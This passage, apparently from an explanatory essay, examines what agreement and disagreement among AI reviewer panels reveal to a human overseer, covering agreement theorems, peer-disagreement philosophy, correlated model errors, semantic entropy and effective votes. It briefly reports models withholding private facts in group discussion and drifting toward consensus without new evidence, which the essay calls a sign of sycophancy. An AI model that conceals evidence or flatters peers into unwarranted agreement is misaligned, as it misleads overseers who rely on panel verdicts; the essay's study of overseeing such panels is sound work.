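Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, independently reached a similar result under a different condition. They require diminishing returns, meaning that learning A's evidence reduces the expected squared error by no more if we already know B's evidence than if we don't. This must remain true after any narrowing of what A and B might have seen. Each narrowing picks out a rectangle in the table of possible evidence pairs, so they call the condition "rectangle substitutes". The coins violate it, because learning one coin reduces the expected squared error by 1/4 if we know the other and by 0 if we don't. Two reviewers with identical evidence satisfy it, since the second adds nothing, but they don't meet Kong and Schoenebeck's definition unless that evidence is trivial or settles the question.

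Frongillo and colleagues also measure success differently. Two parties "ε-agree" if the average squared gap between their estimates is at most 4ε. A party is "ε-accurate" if the average squared gap between its estimate and the pooled estimate is at most ε. When the rectangle substitutes condition holds, parties who ε-agree are 10ε^(1/3)-accurate.

The cube root makes this a weak guarantee in practice. If two reviewers typically differ by about six percentage points, ε is 0.001 and the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing because a squared gap between probabilities can't exceed 1. For the bound to guarantee that they are typically within ten percentage points of the pooled estimate, they must agree to within about 0.006 percentage points. Real performance could be much better than the bound. If the condition fails by a small amount δ, the guarantee weakens only by δ.

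The authors extended the result to other measures of error, because squared error can be tiny even when a disagreement is serious, as when Alice puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in ten billion and Bob puts it at one in a hundred. All of these theorems concern averages over every case the prior allows, so two reviewers don't meet the condition just by happening to announce the same number in one conversation.

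Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025) proved in *Collaborative Prediction* that, even without an assumption about substitutes, ideal reviewers who agree are at least as accurate as the best linear formula that uses both sets of evidence. A linear formula gives each piece of evidence a fixed weight and adds them up, so the information that agreement can miss lies in how the pieces interact. For the two coins, the best linear formula always gives 50%.

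### When a few bits would have been enough

Agreement can be inaccurate even when the parties need to tell each other little. Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening*. They studied games in which agents with a common goal talk and then choose an action. A game's communication complexity, CC, is the fewest bits in which a conversation could achieve a given level of reward. The conditions under which earlier work had shown agreement to be accurate all imply low CC, but low CC alone doesn't make agreement accurate.

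In one of their games, Alice and Bob each receive a random number from 0 to 15 and must name the remainder when the sum is divided by 16. A correct answer earns slightly more if it is 0. To each of them, every remainder is equally likely, so both propose 0 at once and neither proposal reveals anything. They are right one time in 16, although they could have exchanged their numbers in eight bits. In general, two agents can agree and earn only about 2^(−CC/2) of the possible reward. Agreement can do even worse with more agents. In another version, five agents must name four such remainders and are right once in 65,536 games, though 20 bits would have been enough.

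Agreement can also be temporary. In another game, Alice and Bob receive numbers from 1 to 100 that are either equal or one apart, and they must work out which. If each says whether their number is odd or even, those two bits are enough. But suppose they instead announce, simultaneously in each round, which answer they think is more likely, and both hold 50. They both say "different" for 49 rounds, and each round rules out the two numbers at the ends of the remaining range. In the 50th round, both switch to "equal", which is correct. A debate that stopped at the first agreement would have ended with the wrong answer.

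Bedaywi and colleagues therefore define lasting agreement as the point at which no further announcement could change anyone's answer. Two agents in lasting agreement always get at least about 2^(−CC/2) of the reward. But reaching it can take a number of rounds proportional to the range of possible observations, and the guaranteed share is small when CC is large.

### What language models don't mention

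Language models on a panel can share evidence as well as numbers, but often they don't. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built 65 tasks in which the facts that every model knows favor a wrong answer. In one, four models choose where to send people in an evacuation. All four know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Only one knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and only one other knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Neither fact rules out the bridge by itself, but together they do. Two more private facts combine to rule out the tunnel to East Town, which leaves North Hill as the right answer.

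Across 15 models, groups were right 30.1% of the time after discussion, while single models that had all the facts were right 80.7% of the time. On a subset of 18 tasks, the researchers made every model disclose everything in its first message. Accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. So the models could combine the facts once they had them. Longer discussion did not solve the problem, and on three tasks GPT-4.1 groups did worse after 20 rounds than after 15.

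Newer models have the same weakness. In *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek-v4-Pro got 43.1% of these tasks right after discussion in a fixed speaking order, compared with 95.4% when it had all the facts. It reached 100% when a controller chose what to ask next and whom to ask, for example by requesting an unmentioned fact from the model that had spoken least. The controller also flagged "premature consensus" when a group became more than 70% confident early on even though the latest message had added little new evidence. An overseer could similarly check a log for which facts the reviewers had mentioned before they agreed.

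Gao (2026), in *Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks*, compared sharing estimates alone with sharing estimates and explanations, using models from the GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 families. Four models estimated next week's staffing, and each knew one fact the others didn't. When they shared estimates with explanations, 91.7% of groups ended both accurate and in agreement. When they shared only estimates, 3.3% did, even though a careful model could have partly inferred the others' facts from their estimates.

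In a harder version, some facts described the same contract twice or cancelled an earlier one. When members shared explanations, 30.0% of groups produced an accurate median estimate even though their members still disagreed. When members shared only numbers, 15.4% of groups agreed on an inaccurate estimate. An overseer who trusted only the groups that agreed would have rejected those accurate estimates and accepted the inaccurate ones.

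### Counting one reviewer twice

Suppose reviewers do share everything they know. The overseer can still misread their agreement by counting the same evidence more than once.

If two reviewers are each right 80% of the time on code that is as likely to be sound as faulty, and their errors are independent, both are right in 64% of cases and both are wrong in 4%. When they agree, they are therefore right 94% of the time (64 ÷ 68). If the second reviewer instead always copies the first's verdict, they agree every time and are right 80% of the time. If the second copies the first in half of all cases and judges independently in the rest, they are right in 86% of the cases where they agree.

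The copies' consensus at 80% is correct, because their combined evidence supports no higher figure. An overseer who read their two approvals as 94% would be mistaken. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, makes the same point about medical tests. If one person in a thousand has a disease, and a positive result is ten times as likely in people who have it, one positive result raises the chance to about 1%. A second, independent positive would raise it to about 9%, but a second test that errs whenever the first does would leave it at about 1%.

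### When unanimity lowers confidence

Copied votes add no evidence, but they do no harm either. However, another vote in favor can make a conclusion less likely if the overseer isn't sure whether the reviewers are independent, because unanimity is also evidence that they aren't.

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, worked this out for police line-ups. They assumed a 50% prior probability of guilt. In a fair line-up, a witness picks a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13.3% of the time. But a few line-ups are biased, perhaps because the suspect looks conspicuous, and in those each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. Bayes' rule gives the following chances of guilt when every witness picks the suspect.

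| Witnesses, all in agreement | No bias possible | 1 in 10,000 line-ups biased | 1 in 100 line-ups biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.6% | 79.6% | 78.8% |
| 3 | 98.3% | 98.3% | 93.8% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 88.0% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 97.7% | 58.5% |

If one line-up in a hundred is biased, confidence in the suspect's guilt peaks at three unanimous witnesses and never reaches 95%. Even if only one in 10,000 is biased, it peaks at five, and ten unanimous witnesses are less convincing than three. Ten witnesses have only a 0.14% chance of all picking the suspect in a fair line-up, even if the suspect is guilty, compared with 35% in a biased one. Ten matching identifications are therefore strong evidence of bias, and identifications from a biased line-up are not evidence of guilt.

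A dissenter can make the majority more credible when the process may be biased. If one line-up in a hundred is biased, a suspect identified by nine of ten witnesses has an 82% chance of being guilty, compared with 58.5% for a suspect identified by all ten. Gunn and colleagues connect this to a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which acquitted a defendant in a capital case if all the judges voted to convict.

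On an AI panel, the counterpart of a biased line-up might be a misleading code comment that leads every model to judge the retry logic safe. How much this matters depends on how often unbiased reviewers would agree anyway. If independent reviewers are each 80% accurate, but there is a 1% chance that something makes them all approve regardless, confidence after unanimous approval peaks at 97.3% with four reviewers and falls to 97.0% with five. Without the shared bias, five approvals would give 99.9%. On a panel of ordinary size, the bias therefore mainly limits how high confidence can go, and confidence would fall steeply only on much larger panels.

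The model is deliberately crude in assuming that bias affects all witnesses or none, and that biased witnesses provide no information. If they provided a little, confidence would fall and then slowly rise again as more witnesses were added. An overseer also can't infer the rate of shared bias from a unanimous vote. To estimate it, the overseer needs past cases with known answers and can count how often the whole panel was wrong.

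## What disagreement between equals is evidence of

Two ideal reviewers may disagree at first because they have seen different evidence, but on many panels every reviewer reads the same code and some still reach opposite verdicts. Philosophers call the human version of this "peer disagreement." Two people are epistemic peers on a question if they have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. Neither can explain the dispute by pointing to a fact the other hasn't seen, so each has to ask which of them, if either, has misjudged the evidence.

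### Evidence of one's own mistake

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines five friends splitting a restaurant bill. Two of them work out each person's share in their heads. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. They have done this many times, and each has been right equally often when they disagreed. Neither is unusually tired or has had more wine than the other. Christensen thinks each should now consider the two answers about equally likely. The disagreement is equally good evidence of a mistake by either person. Similarly, if my watch shows 4:10 and a friend's watch of the same make shows 4:20, I have no reason to trust mine more just because it is mine.

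Conciliationists hold that peers who disagree should move towards each other's opinions. The best-known version, the equal weight view, says that a peer's opinion counts as much as one's own. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2007) defends this view with the example of two friends who judge a long series of close horse races. Suppose that whenever they disagree about the winner, one friend is 70% confident of being right. After 100 disagreements, that friend would expect to have been right in about 70 of them and would conclude that their own judgment was better, without learning the result of any race. Elga considers this absurd, and the only way to avoid it is for the friend to start out 50% confident of being right when they disagree.

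An overseer who tries to rank reviewers from a log of their disputes faces the same problem. Unless someone has established which verdicts were correct, the log shows only how often each reviewer disagreed with the others.

### Judging the peer apart from the dispute

Under Christensen's requirement of independence, we must set aside our own reasoning about the disputed question when deciding who is more likely to have erred. The friend who got $43 therefore can't argue that the answer is $43, so the person who got $45 made a mistake and is less of a peer tonight. We should then move towards the other person's view to the extent that an error of ours would explain the disagreement as well as an error of theirs.

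Elga's version of the requirement is that when I disagree with someone, my confidence that I am right should equal the probability I would have given, before thinking about the question, to my being right if we disagreed in these circumstances. The circumstances can include who was tired, who had scratch paper and how confident each person felt, but not the details of the calculation, because then I would be using the disputed reasoning to defend itself.

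Independence doesn't require us to take every answer seriously. If the friend says each share is $450, which is more than the whole bill, Christensen would barely lose confidence in his own answer. A common-sense check rules out $450. That check is far more reliable than mental arithmetic, and the friend probably hasn't made it. This is a fact about the kind of reasoning involved, so using it doesn't beg the question. Feeling certain would not be enough to justify dismissing the friend's answer. Christensen imagines two people who can both just "see" whether an eight-digit number is prime and who are both wrong on rare occasions. If they disagree, each should become less confident, however obvious the answer still looks.

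So a reviewer can discount a colleague that didn't run the tests or has a poor record on timing bugs. But it can't discount a colleague merely for missing the double charge, because they disagree about whether there is one.

The requirement is harder to apply when a dispute is connected to many others. Elga describes Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Even if Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she thinks Beth is wrong about most of the related questions, so she doesn't regard Beth as a peer on this one. Elga uses the case to show that the equal weight view doesn't force everyone to give up their convictions. But it also means that people who disagree about many things may have little reason to give weight to each other's opinions, which is little help to someone who has to decide between them.

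### The original evidence still counts

On steadfast views, a person may keep an opinion, or most of it, when a peer disagrees. Kelly gives a moderate version in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*. Suppose the evidence supports a 20% chance that some hypothesis is true. One peer judges it correctly and says 20%, while the other misreads it and says 80%. On the equal weight view, both should move to 50%. Kelly objects that the answer then depends only on what the two peers thought of the evidence, and no longer on the evidence itself.

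Kelly's second case is more troubling for a review panel. The evidence supports 30% confidence in a hypothesis, but both peers misread it, one arriving at 70% and the other at 90%. They compare notes and settle on the average, 80%. If the equal weight view is right, 80% is now reasonable, even though neither peer had a good reason for it before they met and neither has learned anything new about the hypothesis. Two careless reviewers could justify each other's approval of the payment code in the same way.

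Kelly thinks opinions are one kind of evidence among others, so it would be odd if they cancelled all the rest. We treat a red strip of litmus paper as evidence of acid because the two reliably go together. A weather forecaster's opinion is evidence of rain for the same reason, and a machine that predicts rain equally well deserves the same trust.

Kelly thinks that even someone who is right should take other people's disagreement into account. A mathematician who has found a valid proof should lose some confidence when one colleague after another independently rejects it, because even a good reasoner can't be certain of having reasoned well. On Kelly's "total evidence view", what we should believe depends on both the original evidence and our peers' reactions to it. The more peers there are, the more their reactions count, and in a large enough group they far outweigh the original evidence.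 Elga agrees about large groups. If 99 equally good calculators get one answer and I get another, I should accept theirs. Both philosophers assume that the peers judged independently, and models that tend to make the same mistakes don't meet that assumption.

The two sides differ most over a person who has judged the evidence correctly but can't prove it. Elga holds that this person has no more right to insist on their view than the peer who got it wrong, since both feel equally sure. Kelly replies that good and bad reasoning can justify different degrees of confidence even when they feel the same.

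Conciliationism also faces a problem when applied to itself. Weatherson (2013) points out in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* that not everyone accepts the equal weight view, so those who do should become less confident of it. A more recent defence, *More hope for conciliationism*, separates conciliationism from the question of whether higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how well we have judged the evidence, should affect our beliefs about the world at all. That question remains open, but if the answer is yes, some form of conciliationism probably follows.

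### More than one reasonable answer

We have assumed so far that when peers disagree, somebody has made a mistake. Permissivists deny this because they think the same evidence can support more than one rational opinion, as when a court divides on a hard case and no judge is being unreasonable. The opposite view, called the uniqueness thesis, is that any body of evidence supports exactly one level of confidence. In Bayesian terms, this means there is only one rational prior, which few Bayesians believe.

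Kelly argues that the equal weight view needs the uniqueness thesis. Suppose one person is 70% confident in a claim, another is slightly less confident, and both have always accepted that either level of confidence is reasonable. It is hard to see why they should change their minds when they meet.

Christensen answers with a case in which a patient's life is at stake. Two doctors agree on all the facts, but one gives more weight to the simpler theory of the illness and the other to the theory that fits the data better. The first doctor is 65% confident in the simpler theory and the second only 35%. If the simpler theory is true, the right treatment is excruciating. Christensen thinks the first doctor could not order it while admitting that the colleague's 35% is just as well supported. If the colleague's way of weighing evidence is usually as accurate, the first doctor has no reason to trust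 the 65%, and if it is usually less accurate, there is no reason to call it equally rational.

The dilemma is strong when the question has a definite answer. Under permissivism, both reviewers of the payment code could be reasonable in their levels of confidence, but the code either charges the customer twice or doesn't, so one of two opposite verdicts is false. Permissivism is more useful when reviewers judge whether a paper is important enough to publish. They may split because one values novelty and the other rigour. The overseer then has to decide which matters more for this journal, and a better reviewer could not settle that for them.

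### The onlooker's question

Most of this debate is about whether a participant in a disagreement should change their mind. An overseer is usually an onlooker, who asks what they can learn about the case from two other people's disagreement.

It is easier to say what an onlooker should believe, and the rival camps largely agree on it. Kelly imagines a third party who can't see the evidence and knows only that one of two equally well-informed people says 20% and the other says 80%. For that person, 50% is at least as reasonable as any other figure. The onlooker has no reasoning of their own, so the dispute over whether to trust one's own reasoning doesn't arise.

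An onlooker can also use Elga's rule by replacing the participant's prior opinion with the reviewers' track records. Suppose two reviewers are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions. If they disagree and nothing else favours either of them, each has a 50% chance of being right. Now suppose one is right 90% of the time, the other is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. Only the better reviewer is right in 27% of cases, and only the weaker one is right in 7%. When they disagree, the better reviewer is therefore right 79% of the time (27 ÷ 34). That is less than its usual 90%, so even a weaker reviewer's objection should make the overseer less confident in the better one.

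An overseer who can read the code or run a test has evidence beyond the verdicts, so Kelly's argument applies. Averaging two opinions about whether the bank gets the payment twice would be strange when the overseer could simulate a slow bank and find out.

### Forecasters who did not converge

The best-documented attempt to resolve such a disagreement through argument concerned the risks of AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear weapons and disease, for experts on these risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 forecasters took part in four stages over four months. The organisers rewarded them both for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts, so they had a reason to share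 their best arguments.

The forecasters exchanged millions of words, but Karger (2023), in *Forecasting existential risks*, reports "minimal convergence" between them. They disagreed most about AI. Karger calls it puzzling that rational people with an incentive to persuade each other did not come closer to agreement.

The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023, asking 22 people who disagreed about AI to work together to find out why. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Again, neither group moved far, although the project consisted largely of exposing each side to the other's arguments. Unfamiliarity with those arguments therefore probably doesn't explain the disagreement.

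It isn't clear how to split the difference here. The ordinary average of the two figures is about 10%. Taking the geometric mean of their odds, which treats a tenfold difference the same way at any scale, gives 1.7%. A policymaker might act quite differently on those two numbers.

The organisers, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants had limited powers of reasoning and looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, rather than reasoning as ideal Bayesians. Participants also had less to fear from being proved wrong the further ahead they forecast. In support, the organisers note that the people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried others were about the long run.

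The pattern fits that explanation, but it also fits others. People with different priors about the distant future could also agree about next year and disagree about 2100. Or the two groups may never have accepted each other as peers, like Ann and Beth in Elga's example. Experts know the field and superforecasters have a record of good predictions, and each group can regard its own credential as the one that counts. Part of the dispute was also about timing. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports that even some sceptics saw a real chance of catastrophe within the next 1,000 years.

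Adversarial collaborations don't always end in a standoff. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in them. About 34% reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and about 41% gave a more complicated answer. Some had learned under what conditions each side's theory held, which wouldn't show up in a count of changed minds.

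The tournament gives an overseer reason not to read too much into a deadlock. Able, motivated people can argue for months without changing their views, and their persistence doesn't show which side is right. No one can check the forecasts for 2100 yet, whereas a software company can eventually find out whether customers paid twice.

### Are models disagreeing at all?

All of these people had opinions, but Konigsberg argues in *Can AI Agents Agree to Disagree?* that language models have none, and that philosophers' lessons about disagreement therefore don't apply to them.

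The argument has two parts, and the first is about belief. The beliefs in Aumann's theorem are probabilities of states of the world. A language model assigns probabilities to sequences of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and randomly samples its answer from them. It may write that there is a 70% chance of rain because those words are a likely continuation of the prompt, without having assigned rain a probability of 0.7. When a model appears to change its mind in a debate, its input now includes the other model's reply. On Konigsberg's account, the model has produced a new output from a new input and had no belief to revise.

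Second, ideal reviewers differ because of their private evidence, but two copies of a model with the same prompt have observed exactly the same things. Two different models have different training, but Konigsberg counts this as a difference in how they turn inputs into outputs, not as private evidence about the case.

Konigsberg calls the result "pseudo-disagreement". The clearest example is one model that gives two answers to the same question because of random sampling. The world hasn't changed between the two runs, so the difference comes from the model. Agreement is no better evidence about the world, because similar training may lead models to the same answer.

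Konigsberg accepts that divergence can be useful. If many models give different answers, the question may be hard or badly worded, and drawing more samples may produce a correct answer that a single sample would have missed. But Konigsberg treats the sign that a question is hard or badly worded as information about how the question relates to the models' training, not as evidence about the world.

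### What an onlooker needs

That concession gives the overseer most of what they need. If models diverge more often on hard questions, and are also wrong more often on hard questions, then divergence is evidence of error. The overseer needs only this correlation, which can hold whether or not the models believe anything. Konigsberg is right that a thermometer tracks the temperature without believing that it is cold, but if two equally good thermometers read 68 and 72 degrees, anyone who sees both should trust each of them less.

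Even pure sampling noise can be informative. Suppose, for example, that a model answers yes-or-no questions about code changes, half of them easy and half hard. It is right on 95% of its runs on the easy changes and 60% on the hard ones. The overseer can't tell which changes are hard, and runs the model twice on each one, with the same prompt and independent random draws.

| What the overseer sees | Share of changes | Chance that the first answer is right |
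|---|---|---|
| One run only | 100% | 77.5% |
| Two runs that agree | 71.25% | 88.6% |
| Two runs that differ | 28.75% | 50% |

The runs have no private information, and every difference between them is random. Yet when two runs disagree, the chance that the first answer is right falls from 77.5% to 50%. That answer is a claim about the code, so Konigsberg goes too far in concluding that such disagreement gives a human observer no grounds for revising beliefs about the world.

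But the correlation isn't guaranteed. It can reverse if something misleads the whole panel at once, as with the biased line-ups, so the overseer has to check it against past cases with known answers.

Konigsberg's point about information also depends on the overseer giving the reviewers identical prompts. If one reviewer has read the retry code and another the refund code, or if only one has run the tests, at least one has seen something the other hasn't. Their outputs can then differ because of what they observed about the program, and Chu and Shen found that models can turn such private evidence into accurate probabilities.

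Konigsberg could reply that training and text generation can still make a model's output differ from what the model represents internally. That is a good reason to check a reviewer's reliability, but a less reliable reviewer's output can still carry information.

Konigsberg's distinction still helps the overseer decide what to do about a split. If the reviewers had different files or tools, one of them may know something the others don't, so it makes sense to have them share what they saw. If the reviewers were two runs of the same model with the same prompt, neither has information the other lacks. The answer is merely unstable, and the overseer would do better to run a test or ask someone else.

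### Aumann's theorem as an assumption

The agreement theorems may not describe models' disagreements, even if an onlooker can learn from them. In *TRACE*, a proposal for recording how AI systems reach their conclusions, Chang and Chang (2026) call applying Aumann's theorem to debates between models "a modeling assumption, not a theorem". In their view, copies of one base model are strongly correlated and only approximate a common prior. Konigsberg goes further and argues that two distinct models don't share a prior at all, because a model's closest equivalent to a prior is its full set of trained weights, which differ even when the training data are the same. A single model may also contradict itself when someone rewords the question, which a Bayesian would never do.

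This makes the theorem less useful for diagnosis. A long standoff between ideal reasoners is evidence that some condition of the theorem has failed. But when language models debate, some conditions have probably failed before they start, so a standoff adds little to what the overseer already knew. The list of possible causes is still a sensible guide to where to look, but the limits on how long ideal reasoners can disagree don't apply to language models.

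Agreement doesn't guarantee a correct verdict either. Chang and Chang would treat agreement between correlated models as close to uninformative unless new evidence entered the record during the debate, an outside judge reaches the same verdict from that record, and the verdict stays the same under changes that shouldn't matter, such as a different speaking order.

Chang and Chang also propose measuring how much of the movement towards agreement was warranted, meaning the share that coincided with new evidence. Suppose a panel's estimate that the payment code is faulty rises from 50% to 60% when a reviewer produces a failing test, then to 90% over a round in which nobody adds anything. By this measure, only 10 of the 40 points are warranted, and Chang and Chang would take the other 30 as a sign of sycophancy. But the measure would presumably also count the ideal reviewer's move in the nine-line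 example as unwarranted, even though that reviewer was right to move because its colleague had repeated a number. Judging by Gao's experiments, though, models are much less able than the ideal reviewer to infer evidence from a bare estimate.

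## How well first-round disagreement predicts error

The best place to measure the likelihood ratio of a split vote is the first round, when no reviewer can have copied another's verdict.

### Close votes and lone dissenters

In the first round of Shu's experiment, the majority of the seven models was right on 82.2% of 600 programs. It was right on 65.3% of the 98 programs that split the panel four to three, and on 85.5% of the rest.

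The majority made 107 errors, 34 of them on the 98 programs decided by four-to-three votes. An overseer who rechecked only those 98 programs would have found about twice as many errors as in a random sample of the same size, but would have missed the other 73 errors.

A close vote shows where a little more evidence could change the result, but not which side is right. The majority was right on 64 of the 98 programs, so siding with the minority would have lowered accuracy. Shu tried replacing one judge's vote with the outcome of running the program on a fifth of its tests. Changing one vote can only overturn a four-to-three majority, and on programs with that split it raised accuracy by an average of 5.8 percentage points, although the sample was too small to rule out no improvement.

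Another option is to look at where the reviewers' reasoning diverges. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) lined up the solutions that groups of small models gave to the same problem, found the steps where they split, and had another model compare only the reasoning just after each split. When the majority was wrong but at least one model was right, this method picked the right answer 65% of the time on school mathematics problems and 82% of the time on competition problems. A majority vote gets all of those cases wrong by definition. Across all problems, the gain over majority vote was about three percentage points.

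A lone dissenter is a much weaker sign of error than a close vote. Shu followed 291 of the programs, mostly easier ones, through every later round. The panel's first-round majority was wrong on 24 of them. At least one judge had dissented on 16 of those 24, which Shu describes as flagging two-thirds of the errors, but also on 160 of the 267 programs that the panel got right.

Dissent was more informative in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Kohli gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority verdict of 100 human annotators counted as the right answer. The nine models were unanimous on 319 pairs and right on 90.9% of those. When any model dissented, the models' majority verdict was right only 63.1% of the time.

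The counts in both papers give these likelihood ratios.

| Panel | Sign | How often it occurs when the majority is wrong | How often it occurs when the majority is right | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shu, all 600 programs | Four-to-three vote | 32% | 13% | 2.4 |
| Shu, 291 easier programs | Any dissent | 67% | 60% | 1.1 |
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, 1,000 sentence pairs | Any dissent | 90% | 60% | 1.5 |

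On panels this large, some dissent is normal even when the majority is right. Sending every case with a dissenter to a human would have meant reviewing three-quarters of Shu's 600 programs, so it makes more sense to start with the closest votes.

### Asking one model several times

An overseer with only one model can run it several times on the same question and see whether its answers differ. With free-text answers, the difficulty is deciding what counts as a difference, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solved this by grouping answers by meaning. They sampled ten answers to each question and put two answers in the same group if each implied the other. They then measured how widely the answers were spread across groups:

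semantic entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …), where pₖ is the share of answers in group k

Suppose a model reviews the payment code ten times. If all ten reviews report a double charge, even in different words, the semantic entropy is 0. If six report it and four call the code safe, the entropy is 0.97 bits, close to the maximum of 1 for two groups.

The method is meant to catch arbitrary errors. For example, when asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes named the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. The standard measure of such a detector is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for a version that ignored meaning. But Farquhar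 and colleagues warned that the method doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong, such as when it has learned a common misconception.

That limitation now matters more. Semantic entropy still works fairly well on some small models. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) reports scores from 0.65 for Qwen3 4B on medical questions to 0.88 for Llama 3.2 3B on trivia. But *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of only 0.48 to 0.62 for GPT-5.4 on seven benchmarks. On 39% to 99% of the questions that models got wrong, depending on the benchmark, all the sampled answers had the same meaning, so semantic entropy was zero. The comparison with 2024 is rough, because Pawar and colleagues used different questions and grouped answers differently.

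Other signals can fill part of the gap. A score based on a model's token probabilities reached 0.56 to 0.81 on the same seven benchmarks. *BEACON* (2026) combined semantic entropy with 30 other signals and reached 0.82, compared with 0.60 for semantic entropy alone. So repeated sampling is still useful as part of an error detector, but an overseer shouldn't rely on it alone.

The same problem appears when models only have to choose an answer from a list. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that members of a graduate computer science class had collected by asking models each question 50 times. More consistent answers were more often right, but the correlation was weak. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. In a smaller test of newer models,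 Claude Opus 4.7 was consistent on 88% of the questions, and 36% of its consistent answers were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was consistent less often, but only 20% of its consistent answers were wrong.

Some of this consistency came from the order of the options rather than the science. When Ding shuffled them, GPT-4.1's most common choice stayed the same on only 56% of 48 questions. An overseer who reruns a reviewer should therefore vary details that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the order of the files. Repeatable answers can also be wrong. *When Stability Fails* (2026) describes models that returned nearly identical lists of genes on every run, although some lists had no gene in common with the correct one.

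### Why nine judges can count as two

Using different models should help if they make different mistakes. The classic argument is the Condorcet jury theorem, published in 1785. Suppose an odd number of voters choose between two answers, each is right with the same probability above one half, and their errors are independent. Then the majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows. For example, if each reviewer is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 89.6% of the time on a panel of three and 98.0% on a panel of nine.

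Independence here is the condition that defines substitutes, which is that once we know the right answer, one reviewer's error doesn't help us predict another's. The theorem also implies that if each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, a larger panel is more likely to be wrong. So if most models miss a certain kind of timing bug, adding more models makes the panel less likely to catch it.

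Kohli estimated that nine independent voters with the same individual error patterns would have reached 94% accuracy on the sentence pairs. The actual panel reached 72.0%, and its best member alone reached 71.8%. On two similar sets of questions, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, though an overseer would need the right answers to identify that member.

We can express the loss in effective votes, meaning the number of independent reviewers who would provide as much evidence as the actual panel. The formula comes from survey statistics, where people from the same household or town tend to give similar answers.

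Give each reviewer an error score on each case, 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. Suppose every reviewer's score has the same variance, v, and every pair of scores has the same correlation, ρ, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 if the reviewers always err together. The variance of the panel's total score is the sum of n variances, each equal to v, and n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to ρv. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average score:

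variance of the average = (v ÷ n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With m independent reviewers, the variance would be v ÷ m. The two are equal when

m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

When the same nine judges chose the better of two answers in a separate test, their average error correlation was 0.44. The formula gives 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.44) = 9 ÷ 4.52, or 1.99 effective votes. On the sentence pairs, the correlation was 0.39 and the panel had 2.18 effective votes. Adding more judges soon adds little, because the number of effective votes, m, can't exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.44, a thousand judges would give fewer than 2.3 effective votes.

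Kohli tried several remedies. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation slightly. More complex ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy, with one exception. That method did better on one dataset but worse than a simple majority on another. Some of the correlation comes from sentence pairs that people also found ambiguous, but the panel had only 2.67 effective votes even on pairs where at least 80% of annotators agreed. By a rough estimate, ten human annotators provided between four and six effective votes.

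Effective votes measure how much independent evidence a panel provides, not how accurate its majority is. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) changed the answer key so that the majority was wrong on more of the cases where one group of judges shared a bias. The number of effective votes rose from 3.4 to 6.0 even though the panel's decisions became less reliable. An overseer should therefore look for groups of reviewers that fail together as well as at the average correlation.

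### Does mixing providers help?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an overseer can avoid shared errors by choosing models from different companies. It compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions, 71 models on another 14,042, and 20 models on 1,800 pairings of a résumé with a job description. On the second set, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even models with nothing in common would probably exceed 33%, but their agreement would still mislead the overseer.

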